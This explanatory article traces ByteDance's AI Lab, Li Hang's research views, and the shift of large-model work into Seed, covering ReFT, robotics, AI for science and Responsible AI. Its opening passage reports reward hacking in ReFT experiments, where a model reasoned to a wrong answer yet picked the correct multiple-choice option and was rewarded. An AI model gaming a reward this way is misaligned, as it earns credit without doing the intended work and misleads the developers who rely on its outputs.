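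ReFT's highest score was 81.2%, above the 78.0% that Luong and colleagues listed for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. To reach 81.2%, they had ReFT generate 100 solutions to each problem and used a second network to choose one. ReFT partly built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which had generated the worked solutions for the warm-up.

The experiments also exposed a weakness in rewarding only the final answer. In one multiple-choice problem, the model had to find the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 centimetres. It calculated 172, which was not among the options, then chose option C, the correct answer of 198. The program rewarded the faulty reasoning. This is reward hacking, where a model earns rewards without doing what its developers wanted. Another model, Galactica, scored 58.1% with either training method on multiple-choice problems that it solved in words. When the researchers removed the options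 and asked for a number, ReFT raised its score from 40.1% to 45.2%.

Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has since become a standard way to train models to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it famous with its R1 model in January 2025, a year after ReFT. DeepSeek also trained one version without any warm-up on worked solutions. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of such methods, sorts them into four families, one of which uses PPO, the learning algorithm in ReFT. ReFT was early, but its influence is hard to measure because several groups were pursuing similar ideas.

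The similar name "reinforcement fine-tuning" often refers to something slightly different. *OpenRFT* (2024) uses it for specialising a reasoning model in one field, while ReFT was meant to teach reasoning to a model that lacked it. *OpenRFT* could not apply ReFT directly to its task, where the training data had no worked solutions.

### Robots, electrons and Responsible AI

In 2022 the robotics team won the Habitat ObjectNav Challenge, in which a simulated robot has to find an object in an unfamiliar building. The team then began working on robots that handle objects. *Hang Li's homepage* lists three generations of the team's GR models, from 2024 to 2025. The first two learned from large amounts of video before learning to control a robot. Video is much easier to collect than recordings of robots at work, and a model that can predict the next frames of a video has learned something about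 how objects move. In 2025 the team also published Robix, a model that combines planning with talking to people.

The science team worked with Peking University on Schrödinger's equation, which describes how electrons behave. In principle, a solution gives many of a material's properties. But every electron affects the others, so exact solutions quickly become impossible as the number of electrons grows. The researchers used a neural network to represent an approximate solution for real solids. They trained it by calculating the energy its solution implied and repeatedly adjusting the network to lower that energy, because the true resting state of the electrons has the lowest possible energy. The network therefore didn't need known solutions to learn from. The work appeared in *Nature Communications*.

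The Responsible AI team studied how to tell whether a language model is trustworthy, and what to do when it is not. *Trustworthy LLMs*, a 2023 survey by Li Hang and colleagues, divides the subject into seven areas: reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, adherence to social norms, and robustness. It splits these into 29 narrower topics and reports tests of several widely used models on eight of them. Models with more alignment training generally did better, but the benefit varied from topic to topic. The survey is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, especially now that newer models have replaced the ones tested.

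In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), Yao, Xu and Liu of ByteDance Research tried to make a model forget bad behaviour. They trained it to make unwanted answers less likely while keeping its answers to ordinary questions close to the originals. They used this to reduce harmful replies, remove copyrighted text and discourage invented facts. The method needed only examples of bad answers, which are easier to collect than good ones. In their tests, it reduced harmful output more than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method, with 2% of the computing time. However, the model often answered harmful requests with nonsense instead of a refusal. Li Hang was not an author of this paper, but he later co-wrote a broader article on unlearning, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025.

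### What he thought language models lacked

Li Hang set out his views in *Language Models* (2022), an article he wrote in 2021 for *Communications of the ACM*, and returned to them in his ACM interview two months after ChatGPT came out. He wanted developers to take ideas from what the human brain does, more than from how its cells do it.

One idea was to train models on pictures as well as text, since people learn language while seeing the world. He expected such models to be more powerful than those trained on text alone. He was right, although this was fairly easy to predict in 2021, when X-VLM and several rivals already existed. The leading models of 2026 routinely work with images, and ByteDance Seed lists better multimodal understanding first among the improvements in its Seed2.0 model.

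Li Hang's other idea was a new kind of Transformer with two modules, one to determine the content of the output and the other how to express it. The split was similar to the one neuroscientists traditionally made between Wernicke's area of the brain, which they associated with vocabulary and meaning, and Broca's area, which they associated with grammar. He thought this design would make a model's output easier to control. The model might also need less training data, because it could learn words and sentence patterns separately instead of needing examples of every combination. He admitted that building it "must be very challenging".

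The leading models do not use this division. Some send different tokens to different parts of the network, but their developers do not assign grammar to one part and meaning to another. The biological evidence is also weaker than the traditional account implies. The neuroscientist Stephanie Forkel, who has mapped seven language pathways in the brains of 172 people, told Neuroscience News that language is "not a single 'thing' in the brain — it is a system". The division could still be useful in a computer even if the brain has no such division.

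In the interview, Li Hang called ChatGPT a "big success" but said the limitations of its approach were "evident". He referred readers to his article for details, but his proposals suggest he was thinking of how hard it is to control what models write and the enormous amount of data they need. He also wanted deep learning in general to be more reliable, fairer and easier to explain, and to have a proper mathematical theory.

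Control has improved a lot since then, mostly through further training of ordinary Transformers, including the kind of reinforcement learning his team used in ReFT. He seems to have underestimated what the existing design could do. His complaint about data still holds, since language models are trained on vastly more text than any person could read. There is also still no complete theory of why they work so well.

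His recent work focuses more on what surrounds the language model. *A General Framework of AI Agents* (2026) proposes one design for both software agents and robots. A multimodal language model does the reasoning, and developers train the system with reinforcement learning. The system also includes tools, a memory, and components that take in text, images or sound and turn the model's output into speech, pictures or movements. Li Hang again compares the design with the human brain. The framework is broad enough to fit most agents companies are now building, so it is more useful as a description of the field than as a prediction.

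## How did large-model work move from the AI Lab to Seed?

Before 2023, large language models were a small part of the AI Lab's work. Leiphone, citing the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reported that about 10 of the roughly 100 people on the lab's NLP team studied them. Most of the others did translation or improved products such as Xiao An, an assistant inside Douyin that helped protect users from online abuse and fraud. An April 2023 article by the magazine Caijing, reposted on Wenxuecity, gives almost the same figures and attributes them to one unnamed employee, so both counts may come from the same person.

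ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, admitted in January 2024 that the company had been slow. "We are not sensitive enough to external changes," he told staff, according to Slashdot's *ByteDance CEO Urges Staff To Resist Mediocrity*. OpenAI had released its first GPT model in 2018, but ByteDance's half-yearly technical reviews did not discuss GPT until 2023. ByteDance launched Doubao in the second half of that year, after Baidu and Alibaba had released chatbots in March and April, according to South China Morning Post's *ByteDance CEO berates staff for reacting too slowly to ChatGPT*.

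Liang was describing the whole company, and the lab knew more about language models than his account suggests. Li Hang had written an article about them in 2021. But if his researchers were working on language models and the technical reviews never discussed them, the work can't have mattered much to senior management.

### Who led the first effort?

ByteDance formed a large-model team early in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. TechNode, citing 36Kr, reported in *ByteDance to emphasize search and imaging as it develops ChatGPT rival* (2023) that Zhu Wenjia oversaw both the language and the image models. Zhu had joined from Baidu in 2015, been chief executive of Toutiao, and then led product technology at TikTok. ByteDance's search department also reported to him. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Joins China’s Large Language Model R&D Boom Driven by ChatGPT*, that department led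 a language-model team of about ten people.

Caijing published the fullest account that April. It named Zhu, working from Singapore, as first in charge. Xiang Liang, who ran the applied machine learning group, took part from Seattle, and Li Hang from Beijing. Chen Jiaze ran the lab's NLP group day to day. Xiang's group had started a model project called ByteBM, while the lab was considering building on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters.

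Two other reports don't fit this account. In March 2023, Dong reported in TechNode, citing 36Kr, that ByteDance had hired Yang Hongxia to lead the AI Lab and build its language model. Yang had worked on Alibaba's M6, a very large model that handled text and images. But a few weeks later, Caijing reported that she was in Xiang's group and still described Li Hang as the lab's director. He had recently become Head of Research, which may have made the director's job look vacant. In the second report, from August 2026, 36Kr wrote that Li Hang had led the original task force.

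Zhu has the best claim to have led the work overall. The early 2023 reports that named an overall leader, including 36Kr's own, named him, and Leiphone also identifies him as Seed's first head. Li Hang probably led the lab's share of the work, which a writer three years later could easily have mistaken for the whole. Xiang may have done more of the building than either of them, since the South China Morning Post credited him in 2025 with leading the development of the Doubao language model. Most of these accounts rely on unnamed employees.

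The South China Morning Post dates Seed's founding to early 2023, so Seed seems to have grown directly out of Zhu's project. It drew on the lab from the beginning, but the lab continued alongside it for another two years.

### Two years of transfers

The dates in this table come mainly from two TAIBO articles published ten days apart in June 2025, the one mentioned earlier and *ByteDance robot research No.1 Kong Tao leaves his job* (2025). Both rely on unnamed sources.

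| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| From 2023 | The NLP group responsible for language models moves to Seed, followed by the PixelDance video team |
| 2024 | Li Hang starts reporting to Zhu Wenjia, the head of Seed |
| February 2025 | Wu Yonghui joins Seed from Google DeepMind, and Li Hang starts reporting to him |
| April 2025 | ByteDance merges the rest of the lab into Seed |
| June 2025 | Li Hang's status in the internal staff system changes to "labor/consultant" |

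The February change is the best documented. The South China Morning Post spoke to employees who could see the internal reporting system, and TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, also described technical leaders moving from Zhu to Wu. Wu had spent about 17 years at Google, where he worked on search ranking, neural machine translation and the Gemini models. He took over basic research while Zhu kept the applications, and both reported to Liang. In October 2025 Zhu began reporting to Wu as well.

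The April merger brought robotics, AI for science and Responsible AI, the three fields that Li Hang still led, into Seed. It may have been largely a formality, since he had been reporting to the head of Seed for about a year and the South China Morning Post had already counted him among Seed's team leaders in February.

Li Hang's "exit" in June 2025 was also less dramatic than it first appeared. TAIBO first reported that he had "officially stepped down" and listed his departure among other troubles in Seed's management. It later reported that he had retired and that ByteDance had rehired him to run the same teams. The later account fits better with his homepage, which still listed him as leading all three in March 2026. He took his first degree in 1988, so he was probably about 60, long the normal retirement age for men in China. Chinese companies usually rehire retired staff under a service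 agreement instead of an ordinary employment contract, which would explain the new label.

Li Hang seems to have given up robotics about a year later. AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture, Further Centralizes Mgmt of Robotics R&D Resources*, a summary of LatePost's reporting from June 2026, says the robotics team had by then reported to Zhou Chang, Seed's head of multimodal models, for more than a month. Li had become an adviser on academic collaborations. Tsinghua AIR's *Hang Li* now gives his title as chief scientist and distinguished visiting professor, and lists his leadership of the three Seed teams as a past role. A visiting post would allow him to keep advising ByteDance, but it is unclear whether he does.

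### Why build a separate organisation?

Seed had a much stronger position in the company than the lab did in its later years. By 2020 the lab was part of the Data department. Seed has been independent since its founding, and its head reports directly to top management, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026), an account of a talk Zhu gave on 3 December 2026. Seed's staff also have their own incentive scheme, called "Doubao shares".

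From late 2023, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, often met AI researchers, including some who had not finished their doctorates. In 2024 a recruitment programme called Top Seed began offering some new PhDs at least a million yuan a year. Seed now has about 1,000 people, several times as many as the AI Lab had at the end of 2018.

The lab's researchers sat beside product teams, whereas ByteDance assigned Doubao and other AI apps to Flow, an organisation separate from Seed. Seed still had product work to do. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new departments, two of which adapt models for particular uses. One handles office tasks and agents, and the other, run by Zhu, handles consumer chat.

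Some teams at Seed still had frequent reviews. In early 2025 Seed set up a group for long-term research, Seed Edge, without performance reviews or OKRs (a system of goals and measurable results). Elsewhere in Seed, Wu asked for more frequent reports. Some teams that had met only once every three months now report monthly, and some core teams talk roughly every two weeks. There is little public information about the lab's pay and review periods, apart from the half-yearly technical reviews that Liang mentioned, so the difference between the lab and Seed may be smaller than Seed's publicity implies.

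ByteDance seems to have created Seed to serve its products rather than to protect research from their demands, though those demands do help explain why so few of the lab's NLP staff worked on language models. In 2023 the company wanted large models for its products, especially for search in Douyin and TikTok and for cheaper video advertisements. Making the videos accounted for 10–20% of what its advertisers spent on campaigns, according to an employee whom Caijing interviewed. An employee quoted in the same article placed the three leaders on a line from academic research to business use, with Li Hang at the research end, Xiang in the middle and Zhu, whom ByteDance put in charge, at the business end. Seed Edge, which gave long-term work some protection, came two years later.

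The shortage of language-model researchers explains why ByteDance had to hire so many people from outside better than it explains why they joined a new organisation. The company could have expanded its existing NLP group instead, and partly did so when language models became the group's main priority after January 2023.

A wider change in the field also contributed to the move, since training a large model takes data, computing power and engineering from several departments, and ByteDance's rivals were assembling similar teams. But Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent all put their top technical executive or chief scientist in charge, and Alibaba kept the work inside its research arm, Damo Academy. ByteDance also had a research laboratory with a well-known director, but chose someone else to lead the work.

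The lab's weak standing is the most convincing reason ByteDance chose Zhu over Li Hang. In 2023 Zhu's team could use several thousand A100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for training large models, which cost about 100,000 yuan each. They included a batch that ByteDance had originally set aside for its commercial team. As a former chief executive of Toutiao, Zhu was much better placed to compete for those chips than Li, who headed a lab inside another department. ByteDance has not explained its choice, but the employee who compared the three men singled out Zhu's experience of managing engineering and technology together.

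### Zeng Yan and Seedance

The lab's video research did best after the move. Zeng Yan, the first author of the X-VLM and PixelDance papers, is now one of the most prominent people at Seed. *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), dates her transfer to 2023. Leiphone puts it somewhat later, when ByteDance was combining its video projects.

There were two of these projects at first. The lab had PixelDance, while Jiang Lu, a researcher from Google, worked on a different approach called Seaweed. Lu left for Apple in 2025. That June, ByteDance released Seedance 1.0, a video generator that TMTPost considers a descendant of PixelDance in both technology and name.

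At a team dinner in late 2025, 36Kr reported, Zeng proposed training a much larger model, with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues preferred 100 billion, which would cost less and be less likely to fail. Wu and Zhou backed her at the formal review. Seedance 2.0, which generates sound and pictures together, came out in February 2026. By early November, half of its revenue came from outside China.

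Her team has since applied methods from video generation to text. Cola2, a language model the team released in November 2026, uses diffusion to generate a compressed outline of the text, which a second network then turns into words. Each point in the outline covers two tokens on average, so the main network processes a sequence half as long.

Cola2 trained on about 346 billion tokens and beat Meta's Llama-3-8B on two of eight tests, even though Llama had trained on more than 43 times as much text. Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, so these results do not put Cola2 near the leading systems. Cola2's design is interesting partly because it resembles Li Hang's old proposal to separate content from expression, although Zeng's team started from video compression rather than the brain.

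### Robotics without its founders

The robotics team lost its leaders one after another. Kong Tao had joined ByteDance in 2019 as its first robot researcher and started the project with one intern. The team had grown to about 150 members by early June 2025, when he left to found a company. Several colleagues also resigned. TechNode's *ByteDance builds more than 1000 robots with long-term goal of embodied intelligence* (2025) reported that ByteDance had made more than 1,000 robots in two and a half years. The robots in production at the time had wheels but no arms, and moved goods around warehouses and factories.

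Zhou Chang, who had come from Alibaba in 2024, took over robotics in the spring of 2026, but he too has probably left. In August Seed merged his vision-language team into its main language-model organisation. On 26 October someone close to ByteDance told Jiemian (界面新闻) that rumours of his departure were false, according to its article *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅离职创业？* (2026). Five days later *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026), on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relayed a report that he had left to start a company in "physical AI" (AI that acts in the physical world). ByteDance had not responded to that report when Phoenix published.

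By 2 December, *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu, treated his exit as fact and named Zeng as his successor. A day earlier, Leiphone had noted that accounts still conflicted. Phoenix had mentioned an unnamed TikTok employee as a possible replacement, so it is unclear who now runs robotics.

In his December talk, Zhu said Seed was training a robot model directly on its general-purpose model, without adding a separate component to produce actions. If this works, the robotics team will depend even more on the language-model researchers.

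### AI for science and Responsible AI

AI for science has moved closer to business. Its drug-discovery team now leads Anew Labs, which operates as an independent company and has four drug programmes, none yet in human trials. Zhu also said that Seed's general-purpose models had helped design proteins that an outside laboratory then tested successfully.

Two well-known researchers left before that announcement. Xiao Wenzhi, a ByteDance veteran in the field, quit in May 2026 to start a company. Quanquan Gu, an associate professor at the University of California, Los Angeles who had worked on drug discovery at ByteDance, followed in June. Huxiu suggested that drug discovery and other science projects were unlikely to get many resources while ByteDance concentrated on very large models and agents. Gu complained to LatePost that Seed sometimes debated and tested technical plans for months before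 settling on the one it had started with, though that may not be why he left.

The fate of the Responsible AI team is the hardest to trace. In mid-October 2026 Seed set up a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department under Yan Lin, who reports to Wu. 凤凰网's *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026) lists safety assessment and cooperation with outside evaluators among the department's duties. These duties overlap with the earlier work of Li Hang's team. But the article does not mention the Responsible AI team, and it connects the department with a reorganisation of Seed's model testing, whose head, Huang Wenhao, had just left.

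Some of the team's work may also have gone elsewhere. In August ByteDance created a top-level department, alongside Seed, for AI data and *anquan*, a Chinese word that can mean safety or security. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously worked on live streaming and platform responsibility at TikTok. ByteDance still has people working on *anquan*, but there is no public evidence that either department inherited Li Hang's researchers or their projects.
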